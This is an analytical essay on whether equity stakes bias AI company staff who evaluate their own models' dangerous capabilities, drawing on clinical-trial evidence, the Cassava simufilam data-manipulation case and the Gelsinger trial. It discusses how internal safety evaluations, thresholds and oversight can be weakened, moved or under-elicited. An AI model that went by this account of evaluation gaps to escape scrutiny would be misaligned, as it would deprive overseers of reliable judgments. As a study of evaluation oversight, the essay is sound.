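# Equity-holding clinical investigators and AI lab staff who evaluate their own models: how far the analogy applies

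## The two settings and the argument that connects them

A researcher who tests a drug while owning part of the company that makes it has a conflict of interest, meaning a personal reason to prefer one result over another. The researcher usually holds equity, in the form of shares, options or stock units whose value rises and falls with the company's. Medical journals, universities and regulators have worried about such stakes for decades and have rules on disclosing or limiting them.

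Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also pay staff partly in equity, and the sums can be very large. Some of the same staff test whether a new model is dangerous. Critics have drawn the comparison with medicine. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) objected that the firms building the models also evaluate their safety and decide which failures matter, whereas drug companies have no final say over whether trial results suffice for approval. Freedman and Hadfield advocate a bill in Congress that would license outside verification organisations, and their complaint concerns the company's incentives. The argument about staff equity is narrower, because it concerns how a stake affects the judgment of the person who holds it.

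### A drug trial, from protocol to approval

A trial starts with a protocol, the written plan for who will receive what and what the researchers will measure. The sponsor, the company or body that pays for the trial and is responsible for it, normally writes the protocol, often with advice from academic specialists. It specifies a primary endpoint, the one outcome, chosen before the trial starts, that will determine success or failure, such as survival after two years or the change in a memory score after twelve months. Before a large late-stage trial in the United States, the sponsor usually discusses the endpoint with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and enters it in a public registry. Sponsors can still amend the endpoint, but the registry keeps the earlier version, so anyone can see the change.

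An ethics committee has to approve the protocol. Then the clinical investigators take over: the researchers who run the trial on patients, usually as employees of a hospital or university and not of the drug's maker. They recruit patients, give the treatment and record what happens. In a double-blind trial chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, and neither patient nor investigator knows which it was. An investigator with shares in the sponsor may badly want the drug to work, but as long as the blind holds she can't tell which patients to score generously. (It doesn't always hold. Side effects can give the drug away, and some trials have no blind at all.)

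While the trial runs, investigators report serious harms to the sponsor. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts called a data and safety monitoring board also reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. At the end, statisticians analyse the data according to a plan they wrote before the trial was unblinded. They generally work for the sponsor or its contractor, which people often overlook when they cite medicine as a model of independence. The sponsor then sends the results to the FDA, which has its own reviewers examine the data and decides whether the drug may be sold.

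### How an AI company judges a new model

The nearest thing to a primary endpoint is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that the company sets in its own safety policy and that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. One threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at "High" could amplify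 existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at "Critical" could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each new release also comes with a system card, where the company reports its tests and safety judgments on that model. No one inside the company is blinded. The testers know which model they are testing, who built it and roughly what consequences an unwelcome result would have.

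*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician with experience of clinical trials, looks for an AI counterpart to each role in the drug industry. It lists "Not a standard" for each of the groups that watch for harm, which are ethics committees, safety monitoring boards and independent auditors. That is now a little out of date, because Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators, people or organisations that assess a model or company without working for it. It has made one group an embedded evaluator, with access to staff, documents and systems close to an employee's. But these arrangements are new and voluntary.

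At Anthropic and OpenAI, interpretation and approval are closely linked. Anthropic circulates its experts' draft report for internal criticism and usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the model. The board and the Trust are told of the decision promptly, but they have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

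The finding is the judgment of what a model can do, and the decision is what the company then does about it. In drug approval, the sponsor produces a finding, and the FDA checks it and makes the decision. At Anthropic, the same two officers have the last word on both the finding and the decision.

### The argument in premises

Stated with its parts showing, the analogy runs roughly like this:

- **P1:** In clinical trials, equity stakes go with more favourable judgments of the product.
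- **P2:** AI staff who judge their employer's models are similar to those researchers in the relevant respects.
- **Conclusion:** Outsiders should discount the staff's judgments, or the companies should remove the stakes.

P1 is a claim about correlation. Studies of it often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of a favourable result among trials with a financial tie divided by the odds among trials without one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio above 1 has at least three possible explanations. The stake may bias the researcher's judgment. Researchers who already believe in a drug, perhaps too much, may be more likely to buy or accept shares in it. Good drugs may also attract investors, in which case the favourable results are correct.

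The choice between the conclusion's two remedies, discounting the result or removing the stake, depends on what explains the correlation. Discounting makes sense if the stake biases judgment, and also if over-optimistic people acquire stakes, because the result is slanted the same way in both cases. Removing the stake helps only if the stake causes the bias. Someone who joined an AI company because she trusts it to be careful will still trust it after selling her shares. If good products explain the whole correlation, neither remedy is justified.

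P2 has hardly any direct evidence behind it, so for now the case has to rest on the resemblance between the two settings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgments, starting from work on auditors and other professionals.

Rejecting P2 outright is awkward because AI companies act on something like it when they hire outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic makes it a condition of independence that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Its policy extends the bar on financial interests to the reviewing organisation itself and to everyone above the reviewers in the reporting chain, but sets no matching condition for the internal experts who draft the report or the two officers who approve it.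 One can defend the difference on the grounds that the public needs outside reviewers for their credibility and insiders for what they know. But if a financial stake is enough to disqualify an outsider's reading of the evidence, it's hard to see why the same stake wouldn't affect an insider's.

Resemblance in general doesn't settle much, though, and four differences between the settings could each make bias more likely, less likely, or neither.

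- A trial has a fixed endpoint, and an AI company's threshold can move. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and it writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A sponsor who put that sentence in a protocol would have no primary endpoint. OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, set about rewriting its framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. A rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them, so movement alone proves nothing about bias. It does create room for it.
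- A drug needs a regulator's approval, while the AI companies described here approve their own releases. An investigator's rosy reading has to get past people with no shares in the drug.
- The investigator's stake may amount to a bet on one product, especially in a small firm with a single drug. An AI employee owns a slice of a whole company with many models. That loosens the link between any one finding and the holder's wealth, and it also means that she loses money if a released model causes a disaster. Against this, news about a flagship model may move the value of everything else the company does.
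- Trial findings can be clear in a way that findings about dangerous capabilities often aren't. A patient is alive after two years or not. Whether a model "significantly" helps a would-be attacker is a matter of judgment.

The companies themselves concede the last of these. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Informed readers can also disagree about the same material. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

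Small samples make this worse. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* describes a typical assessment as a team of three to ten experts trying to draw a dangerous capability out of a model, and applies the rule of three from trial statistics. If each of *n* independent teams has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Three thousand failed attempts would therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one such team in a thousand can succeed. Ten failed attempts rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, and a single one rules out only rates above 95%. The paper's author, a physician, estimates that 3,000 attempts by well-funded teams would cost about $3 billion, so nobody is likely to run them. In practice experts fill the gap with judgment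 about how the model behaved, and the argument about equity concerns that judgment.

### Three ways a stake can act

Talk of "bias" runs together several mechanisms that leave different traces.

In the crudest case, deliberate distortion, someone knows that a result is bad and reports a good one, or buries it. This often needs accomplices, and it leaves records that an investigation could find if there were one. In AI, an investigation can't be assumed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. This limit on what outsiders can check isn't evidence that any company has done so.

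Motivated interpretation means reading unclear evidence in the direction one would like, without intending to deceive. For example, when a model partly completes a dangerous task, an evaluator has to decide whether it nearly succeeded or was never close. Even a scrupulously honest evaluator can lean toward the answer she prefers. This bias depends on ambiguity, so a clearly defined endpoint leaves little room for it. Telling evaluators to be honest doesn't help, because they already are.

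A conflict of interest can also affect the choice of what is tested and who does the testing, even when every sentence in the final report is true and fairly interpreted. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies scope their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. They infer this mainly from commercial incentives, and their cases are largely harms to children and old people, so the paper is weak support for a claim about weapons tests. Anthropic provided a more concrete example in October 2024, when it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as giving it several tries and keeping the best one. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low. It had also replaced the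 placeholder tasks named in its policy with others that it considered a better test.

Drug safety trials are a closer match for tests of whether an AI model is dangerous than trials of whether a treatment works. A weak trial of whether a drug works usually hurts the sponsor, because a real effect fails to show up. A weak test for side effects or for dangers in a model makes the product look safe, which is the result its developer wants.

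Outsiders can see most easily how testers are selected. In *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, experts raised the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Companies have even more control over internal testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks; OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Whoever is right, a company can reorganise the people who test its models, which no drug sponsor can do to the FDA.

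A financial stake can also influence the decision to release a model, even when it doesn't bias anyone's reading of the evidence. Better evaluations wouldn't solve this problem, because an executive may judge a model's danger quite accurately and still prefer to release it if delay would cost her money and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Investigator or employee?

AI evaluators are usually compared to clinical investigators, but they work for the company whose product they test, while a clinical investigator typically works for a hospital. People expect the investigator to be independent of the drug's maker, which is why they are unpleasantly surprised to learn that she owns its shares. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* pairs the AI lab with the sponsor and gives no counterpart for the principal investigator, except to suggest that companies might one day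 appoint "AI Officers". On that mapping, the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations correspond to the scientists and statisticians a drug company employs.

Those scientists also commonly own shares in their employer, and they generally aren't expected to sell them. They are assumed to be partial, so hospital investigators, monitoring boards, and a regulator with the final say act as checks on them. The medical precedent for employees is therefore mostly a precedent for outside checks. It gives good support to the conclusion's claim about discounting insiders' judgments, but rather less to its claim about removing their stakes.

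The mismatch also makes the size of the bias harder to estimate. An employee's salary, career, friendships at work and, often, sincere belief in the company's mission all push her in the same direction as her shares. Her total bias could well be larger than that of a hospital doctor with a comparable stake, but equity could account for a smaller part of it. If so, removing the equity would achieve less than the trial evidence suggests.

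The analogy is imperfect because AI lab staff work for the developer and also do the investigator's job, running the tests and seeing the results first-hand with no hospital in between. Medicine tries to keep these two roles separate. The outside evaluators whom the companies have started to admit are a closer match for the investigator, and the medical rule about equity applies to them with little adjustment.

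## Fixed endpoints: 509 randomised trials and the drug simufilam

The first premise of the analogy is that people who hold equity in a company judge its product more favourably. Trials with a yes-or-no primary endpoint are a good test of this because they leave little room to argue afterwards about what would have counted as success. In *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) reviewed trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2013 and September 2015. They kept the 509 that compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or a heart attack, and called a result favourable when the treatment beat the control on that outcome by a statistically significant margin. They judged each result before looking up who had paid for the trial and what its authors had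 declared.

In 81 of the trials, at least one author declared stock in the company that funded the work.

| | Favourable | Not favourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stock-owning author (81 trials) | 61 | 20 | 75% |
| Without one (428 trials) | 172 | 256 | 40% |

The lower row comes from subtraction. Across all 509 trials, 233 results were favourable (93 with non-profit funding, 47 with mixed funding and 93 with industry funding). Subtracting the 61 favourable results from trials with a stock-owning author leaves 172. The odds of a favourable result were 61/20, or 3.05, with a stock-owning author and 172/256, or 0.67, without one. Dividing the first by the second gives the published odds ratio of 4.54. A regression that also adjusted for the funding source and the authors' other ties, such as fees, grants and employment, lowered the ratio to 3.53 (95% confidence interval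 1.59 to 7.86).

An odds ratio of 3.53 doesn't mean that success is three and a half times as likely. To get a probability, start from the 40% success rate of trials without a stock-owning author. Its odds are 0.67, and multiplying by 3.53 gives 2.37. Odds of 2.37 correspond to a probability of 2.37/3.37, or about 70%. The ends of the confidence interval give 52% and 84%. (The conversion is rough, because the adjusted ratio compares trials with similar funding and ties, while the 40% is an average over very different trials.)

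### What could produce the gap

Industry funding can't fully explain why trials with a stock-owning author succeeded more often. It may explain part of the difference, since industry-funded trials succeeded 63% of the time, against 38% for non-profit ones. Of the 81 trials with a stock-owning author, 74 had only industry funding and the other seven had mixed funding. But the difference also appears within industry-funded trials, which can be worked out from the published totals without a regression. Half of the 148 industry-funded trials had a stock-owning author. Stock-owner trials had 61 favourable results, and at least 54 of these must have come from industry-funded trials, because only seven stock-owner trials had mixed funding. The success rate among industry-funded trials was therefore between 73% and 82% with a stock-owning author and between 43% and 53% without one, a gap of at least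 20 percentage points.

Chance doesn't explain it well either. The interval around 3.53 implies a p-value of roughly 0.002, which is still under 0.02 when multiplied by eight to account for the eight kinds of tie in the final regression.

The published tables don't show how many of the stock-owning authors were employees of the funding company, but it could easily be most of them. Of the 148 industry-funded trials, 113 had at least one author employed by the funding company, and companies commonly pay employees partly in stock. That makes the result weaker evidence about hospital investigators but arguably more useful for the comparison with AI, since AI lab staff are employees too.

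The same data don't settle whether owning stock matters beyond having a job at the company. Employment had an odds ratio of 2.86 before adjustment and 0.79 after it, which seems to suggest that stock ownership, not employment, explains the association. But the interval around 0.79 runs from 0.32 to 1.96, so the data are consistent with employment either cutting the odds to a third or nearly doubling them. This is probably because the two ties occur together so often that few trials can separate their effects. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution here because the various ties aren't fully independent.

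Another possible explanation is that the drugs were good. A company chooses which of its candidates to put through a large trial, and it has good reason to hold back the weak ones. Stock-owning authors may also cluster at large listed companies, which have more candidates to choose from. Non-profit funders often want to know whether a treatment already in use works at all, so a negative result is nearly as useful to them as a positive one. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also caution that industry trials in these journals may often be the first big trials of a new treatment, and early positive trials tend to show larger effects than later ones. A cross-sectional study, which looks at each trial once, cannot separate the effect of good drugs from that of biased researchers.

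By contrast, a 2013 study by Aneja and colleagues concluded that authors' declared financial ties make no difference to the outcomes of large cardiovascular trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cite it as earlier work that found no link between stock ownership and favourable outcomes, and suggest that under-reporting might explain the disagreement. The earlier study covered papers from 2000 to 2008, and journals adopted a standard disclosure form only from 2009. The suggestion is statistically plausible, because an owner who declares nothing is counted in the comparison group, which shrinks the gap between the groups. But it also conveniently favours the newer study, and heart trials may simply differ from the rest.

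More recently, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what a trial protocol should contain, cited a study of 190 trials in which those with declared conflicts of interest had more positive results. That comparison covers conflicts of any kind, so it can't separate the effect of shares from that of a speaker's fee. The 2017 study is therefore the main evidence on equity in particular. It supports the premise as a claim about correlation but doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to bias.

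It does narrow down where the bias would have to act. A failed trial written up in glowing terms would still appear in the table as unfavourable. If equity slanted these results, it mostly did so before the final interpretation, through the choice of patients or comparison treatment, or through the measurements. However, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado do not describe checking the published endpoints against the public registries, so a few of the "primary" outcomes could be later substitutes.

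### Simufilam: the same samples, measured twice

In the case of simufilam, two laboratories analysed samples from the same patients, and the one with a stake in the drug got the better results. Simufilam, then called PTI-125, was the main drug candidate of Cassava Sciences, a small company in Austin, Texas, that hoped to treat Alzheimer's disease with it. Lindsay Burns, the company's senior vice president of neuroscience, had invented it with Hoau-Yan Wang, a medical professor at the City University of New York. Her husband, Remi Barbier, had founded the company and ran it.

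In September 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, announced settlements with all of them. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cassava, Barbier and Burns were negligent, not that they intended to deceive. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) makes findings against Wang, including deliberate manipulation. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, and they were never tested at trial.

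Wang's stake is the best documented. He owned Cassava stock and unexercised options, and drew a monthly consulting payment. He also qualified for a bonus plan that let the board pay cash when the company's valuation reached certain benchmarks. The SEC doesn't say how large his holdings were. Barbier and Burns received stock options in October 2023, three years after the disputed announcement. The SEC doesn't list what they held in 2020, though a founder would probably have held something.

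The first patient trial, in 2019, tested the drug for 28 days without a placebo group. Wang analysed the patients' spinal fluid for biomarkers, substances whose levels researchers take as signs of the disease, and reported improvement in all 13 patients. In a second, double-blind trial, 64 patients took a placebo, 50 mg or 100 mg of the drug for 28 days. This time Cassava had a European laboratory test seven biomarkers, and Wang tested two that the laboratory couldn't measure.

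The European laboratory found no meaningful effect. On 15 May 2020 Cassava announced in a press release headline that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, and its share price fell that day from $7.61 to $1.63.

Burns, other employees and some outside scientists distrusted the European results because the measurements showed so much unexplained variation. Cassava asked Wang to reanalyse the seven biomarkers using the fluid left in his laboratory. In September 2020, Cassava announced that every biomarker had improved significantly compared with placebo. In its press release, it credited "an academic lab" without naming Wang and claimed that blinding had eliminated "any possibility of bias". The share price rose from $3.40 to $8.41 in a day, and the company later raised more than $260 million.

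But Wang was no longer blinded. The day before the May press release, according to the SEC, Burns had sent him a statistical summary of the first results and asked him to evaluate the European data. The summary gave the highest and lowest values in each treatment group. Wang still had his own results for two biomarkers, listed by patient number, so he could match them to those values and identify the patients' groups. He did this for 23 of the 64 patients and kept the matches in spreadsheets.

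The SEC found that he then used this knowledge to manipulate the new results. In the second round, nearly all patients improved except those he had identified as taking the placebo, and the drug patients he had identified generally improved more than the other drug patients. When the SEC left out the patients he had identified, the three groups no longer differed significantly. This is weak evidence by itself, because dropping a third of the patients from a small trial would also make a real effect harder to detect. Stronger evidence is that the pattern doesn't appear in the two biomarkers Wang tested before he learned anyone's treatment.

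A mistake in the spreadsheets may be the most damaging detail. Wang had marked a patient who was taking 50 mg as taking the placebo. The SEC's wording implies that this patient's results matched the placebo label, whereas a real drug effect would have reflected the actual dose.

If the findings are right, the two rounds amount to a crude experiment on one person. Wang had the same shares, laboratory and attachment to his invention in both, but the suspicious pattern appeared only after he could tell the patients apart. So his stake didn't produce slanted data until he also had the opportunity. We can't tell from this case how much the shares mattered compared with his pride as an inventor or his nearly two decades of work with the company.

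### The memory tests

The patients had also taken memory tests, and the SEC alleges that Burns reported the results selectively. The trial's protocol and statistical plan called for reporting results for every patient tested. On the main test, which counts errors in remembering patterns and their locations, the placebo group had improved most. Burns, who by then had the codes showing what each patient had taken, first removed patients who had missing data or hadn't taken the drug. She then used cut-offs on scores from before treatment to remove the best and worst performers, until the drug groups appeared to do better than placebo. In all, she removed 40% of the patients.

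| Average fall in memory errors over 28 days | Placebo | 50 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data set | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| After the exclusions, as presented to investors | 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Although the cut-offs applied to all three groups, the procedure was flawed because whoever chose them had the treatment codes and stopped adjusting them once the groups separated. Cassava disclosed in one presentation that it had removed "the most and least impaired subjects", but according to the SEC it did not tell investors until July 2024 that these made up 40% of the subjects.

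A second test assessed spatial working memory. Burns and the test's developer had picked two key measures in advance, and neither showed a clear benefit. After seeing the results by treatment group, Burns chose a third measure, total errors, and Cassava reported only that one. Burns told investors that improvement in both dose groups on two different tests gave "a lot more confidence".

Even a useless drug would have had a high chance of yielding something to report. Suppose the drug does nothing and the three groups are the same size. Each group is then equally likely to come out worst on a given measure, so there is a one-in-three chance that both dose groups beat the placebo. With three unrelated measures, the chance that both beat it on at least one is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The real measures overlap, so the true figure lies between a third and 70%.

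Burns may have believed in what she was doing. She called the exclusions a "sensitivity analysis", an accepted method of rerunning the numbers under different assumptions, and the SEC accused her only of negligence. If the allegations are accurate, her conduct fits motivated interpretation and selective reporting at least as well as it fits fraud.

### How the legal cases ended

The SEC (2024) announced that Cassava had agreed to pay $40 million, Barbier $175,000 and Burns $85,000. Barbier accepted a three-year bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company, and Burns a five-year bar. They admitted nothing, and Cassava Sciences (2024) described the matter as "negligence-based disclosure charges". Wang agreed to a $50,000 penalty.

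The criminal case concerned Wang's grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, which had awarded him around $16 million. Cohen and Taylor (2024), in *US professor charged with manipulating data for Alzheimer's drug trial*, reported that federal prosecutors charged him in June 2024 with fabricating data in those applications. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the indictment "in the interests of justice", according to Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws*. The court dismissed it with prejudice, so prosecutors can't bring the same charges again. Dykema (2025), the law firm that defended Wang, called this a complete vindication and blamed short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, for starting the affair. In February 2026 Reuters carried Cassava's statement that the department had also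 ended its investigation of the company.

The dismissal leaves Wang with no criminal conviction. It doesn't change the SEC's findings on the 2020 trial, because the criminal charges were about grant applications. Critics of a drug can have financial interests too, as did the people behind the petition that first raised doubts, who had a stake in the share price.

### The phase 3 trials

Cassava then ran two much larger phase 3 trials, the stage that normally precedes an application for approval. The primary endpoints in both were the change in a cognition score, where higher is worse, and the change in a daily activities score, where lower is worse.

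In the first trial, 804 patients took the drug or a placebo for a year. NeurologyLive reports that cognition worsened by an average of 2.8 points with simufilam and 3.2 with placebo (p = 0.43). If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 43% of the time. Alzheimer's News Today's *Simufilam fails to meet Phase 3 trial goals; development discontinued* reports that in the second trial, patients on the drug worsened slightly more, by 5.26 points on 50 mg and 4.97 on 100 mg, compared with 4.7 on placebo. Their daily activities also declined slightly more. None of these differences was significant.

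Some findings from the phase 3 trials could have supported a more hopeful account. *Phase 3 randomized clinical trials of simufilam in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease* (Kupiec, Porsteinsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with mild disease in the second trial declined more slowly on the drug through week 64 (p = 0.019). The difference had disappeared by week 76, when 45% of the data were missing, and it never appeared in the first trial. Patients with high levels of one blood marker seemed to benefit in the first trial but not in the second. Cassava had based its 2020 announcement of better memory on findings of roughly this kind. The 2026 paper, which Burns co-authored, gives them less prominence than the conclusion that simufilam missed its endpoints.

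The endpoints deserve only part of the credit for that. By the time the paper came out, Cassava had given up on simufilam for Alzheimer's disease and Burns had left the company, so there was little left to gain from a favourable reading. The company's announcement in November 2024 is better evidence of the endpoints' effect, because its future still depended on the drug then and it reported the failure anyway. Having two trials also helped, because each showed that the other's favourable subgroup result was due to chance.

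### What fixing an endpoint achieves

Because Cassava had fixed its endpoint in advance, it had to announce in May 2020 that simufilam had missed it, and shareholders lost most of their investment in a day. A vaguer goal, such as "evidence of benefit on disease markers or cognition", would have let the company pass over that result and move straight to the memory tests.

But the endpoint settled only what the trial would measure. Cassava kept the same biomarkers but had them measured again by someone who had a stake in the results and knew part of the answer. Its stated reason, noisy data, was respectable and may have been sincere, but it matters whether Cassava would also have repeated the analysis if equally noisy data had looked good. A protocol can address this by stating in advance when a repeat is allowed and who will do it.

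A fixed endpoint also can't correct for choices that come before it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, tells readers to consider authors' conflicts of interest when they assess the comparison treatment and the criteria for admitting patients. A drug can meet a fixed endpoint because the comparison treatment was weak. Fixing the endpoint can't correct for false data from the clinics either. In Science's *Alzheimer's drug developers accuse clinical trial sites of faking data* (2026), the Stanford law professor Hank Greely notes that a few bad records can change the outcome of a large trial whose result is borderline, and that the fees paid to trial sites create a motive for fraud.

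Fixing endpoints in advance does provide a record. The SEC could say that Burns had departed from the plan because it included a promise to report every patient and a list of key measures that predated the codes. Even so, Cassava took almost four years to tell investors about the missing 40%, and in that time it raised $260 million and enrolled hundreds of patients in further trials.

An AI company may be able to change the definition of its own capability threshold, and this lack of a fixed endpoint makes bias more likely. Staff with a stake can influence a test's design and measurements, as researchers in a trial can, and they can also influence what the result means after they have seen it. The 2017 odds ratio doesn't measure how much bias this adds, because it comes from trials in which researchers mostly couldn't change what a result meant after seeing it. An unknown part of the ratio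 may also reflect good drugs.

Disclosing that a result involved a judgment call is useful only to readers who can see the evidence behind the judgment. Cassava's investors knew that it had removed some patients, but without the full results they couldn't tell that this had reversed the finding. Disclosure does still give readers some warning, whereas a rigid endpoint may push bias into places where nobody looks.

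Freezing the threshold would therefore only put an AI company in Cassava's position in May 2020, with a definite result but staff who could run the test again if they wanted a different one. Its evaluators also work unblinded, as Wang did for a third of his patients. For tests that produce written answers, the company could probably fix this by mixing the new model's answers with those of older models and having people score them without knowing which is which. It could also commit beforehand to counting every run. Blinding wouldn't work for every test, since an expert who spends a week probing a model will know which model it is. And some of the most important tests assess only whether a product is safe. Some medical trials do the same, and those have no efficacy endpoint to fix.

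## The Gelsinger trial: equity in a study of safety

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died in a University of Pennsylvania (Penn) trial that mainly tested whether a gene therapy was safe. James Wilson, the scientist responsible for the trial, owned a large part of a gene therapy company called Genovo. The case is weaker evidence of how equity affects a researcher's judgment than its reputation suggests. But the researchers had to decide whether to continue after an unclear warning sign, and people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face much the same decision.

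### A trial that looked for harm

Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Babies with no working enzyme usually die young. Gelsinger's form was milder, and diet and drugs mostly controlled it. Wilson's institute had put a working copy of the OTC gene into a disabled cold virus (the vector), and doctors infused it into an artery leading to the liver.

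This was a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes six groups of three subjects, each group receiving roughly three times the previous group's dose. The top dose was a seventeenth of the dose at which an earlier version of the vector had killed monkeys. Because the newer version was also less toxic in mice, the team believed they had a 100- to 1,000-fold safety margin. Every subject received the vector, so there was nothing to blind. The researchers chose adults with mild disease, partly because they doubted that the parents of a dying newborn could consent freely. These adults had little to gain, and the consent form said the researchers expected no long-term improvement.

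The protocol set the conditions for stopping the trial in advance. It classed Grade I and II toxic effects as mild and Grade III or higher as significant. If two patients had Grade II effects, the trial would go on hold until the researchers, two hospital ethics boards and the FDA accepted an explanation. A single Grade III effect would halt the trial.

Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. The first, a 19-year-old woman, had a fever and flu-like symptoms and recovered. Gelsinger died 98 hours after the infusion. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded in *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002) that the vector had most likely set off a runaway immune reaction. The committee also suspected a dose-response "elbow", a dose above which toxicity rises sharply. If so, good results at lower doses were weak evidence that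 the next dose was safe. The groups were also small. Three subjects without a severe reaction rule out, with 95% confidence, only true rates above about 63%, since 0.37³ is roughly 5%, and the team had seen only one subject at the highest dose before Gelsinger.

### The FDA's charges and the replies

The most serious charge was that the trial should already have stopped. FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) listed five earlier subjects with unexplained Grade III effects that the vector could have caused. A second FDA notice (2002) kept only two of these as breaches of the stopping rule, both involving raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. Wilson's team had revised the section containing that rule in July 1998, within weeks of a Grade III liver reading on 25 June, but never sent the revision to the FDA, so the agency held the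 team to the old text. The FDA didn't quote the new wording, so we can't tell whether the team had loosened the rule.

The institute conceded part of this in *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, published in Penn Almanac. It said it should have sent the FDA data on two subjects' toxic reactions in October and November 1998, rather than in January 1999, and should have discussed the reactions with the agency before proceeding. But it pointed out that the FDA had held full reports on both for more than six months when it approved the sixth and last group in August 1999. The FDA also acknowledged in 2000 that, after discussing some of the Grade III events, it had let the team enrol another subject.

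To be eligible under the protocol, a subject needed a blood ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre. Gelsinger's was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The team had raised the limit from 50 and left that change out of a list of dozens of amendments it gave Penn's ethics board. Wilson explains that ammonia fluctuates in this disease, that the protocol didn't specify which measurement counted, and that the clinicians thought the fluctuation medically unimportant. He concedes that the protocol did not allow that last judgment. The FDA also objected that Gelsinger was the second subject in his group, because it had agreed with Wilson in 1996 that only the third subject in a group could be a man, whose condition might be more fragile. The institute replied that nothing linked his ammonia level or his sex to his death, and noted that the FDA had never claimed a link with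 ammonia.

The team made a different eligibility error under an unambiguous rule. The protocol required an antibody level below 1,280, and the FDA refused a request to drop the requirement. About two weeks after the refusal, the team infused a subject whose level was exactly 1,280. Wilson later accepted that nobody should have been confused about the meaning of "less than".

The reports to the ethics boards consistently played down the treatment's side effects. In August 1998, about seven weeks after one subject's liver enzymes had reached 5.5 and 7.9 times the upper limit of normal, Wilson wrote to Penn's board that there had been no significant toxicity related to the treatment. The letter mentioned enzyme rises of less than 1.5 times the limit but omitted the larger ones. A table of side effects covered only the first 48 hours after infusion, so it left out later reactions. Wilson replied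 that the next annual report contained the correct figures. FDA answered that the board had to rely on the wrong figures when it considered higher doses, and that the cover letter to the corrected report still claimed that everyone had "remained well".

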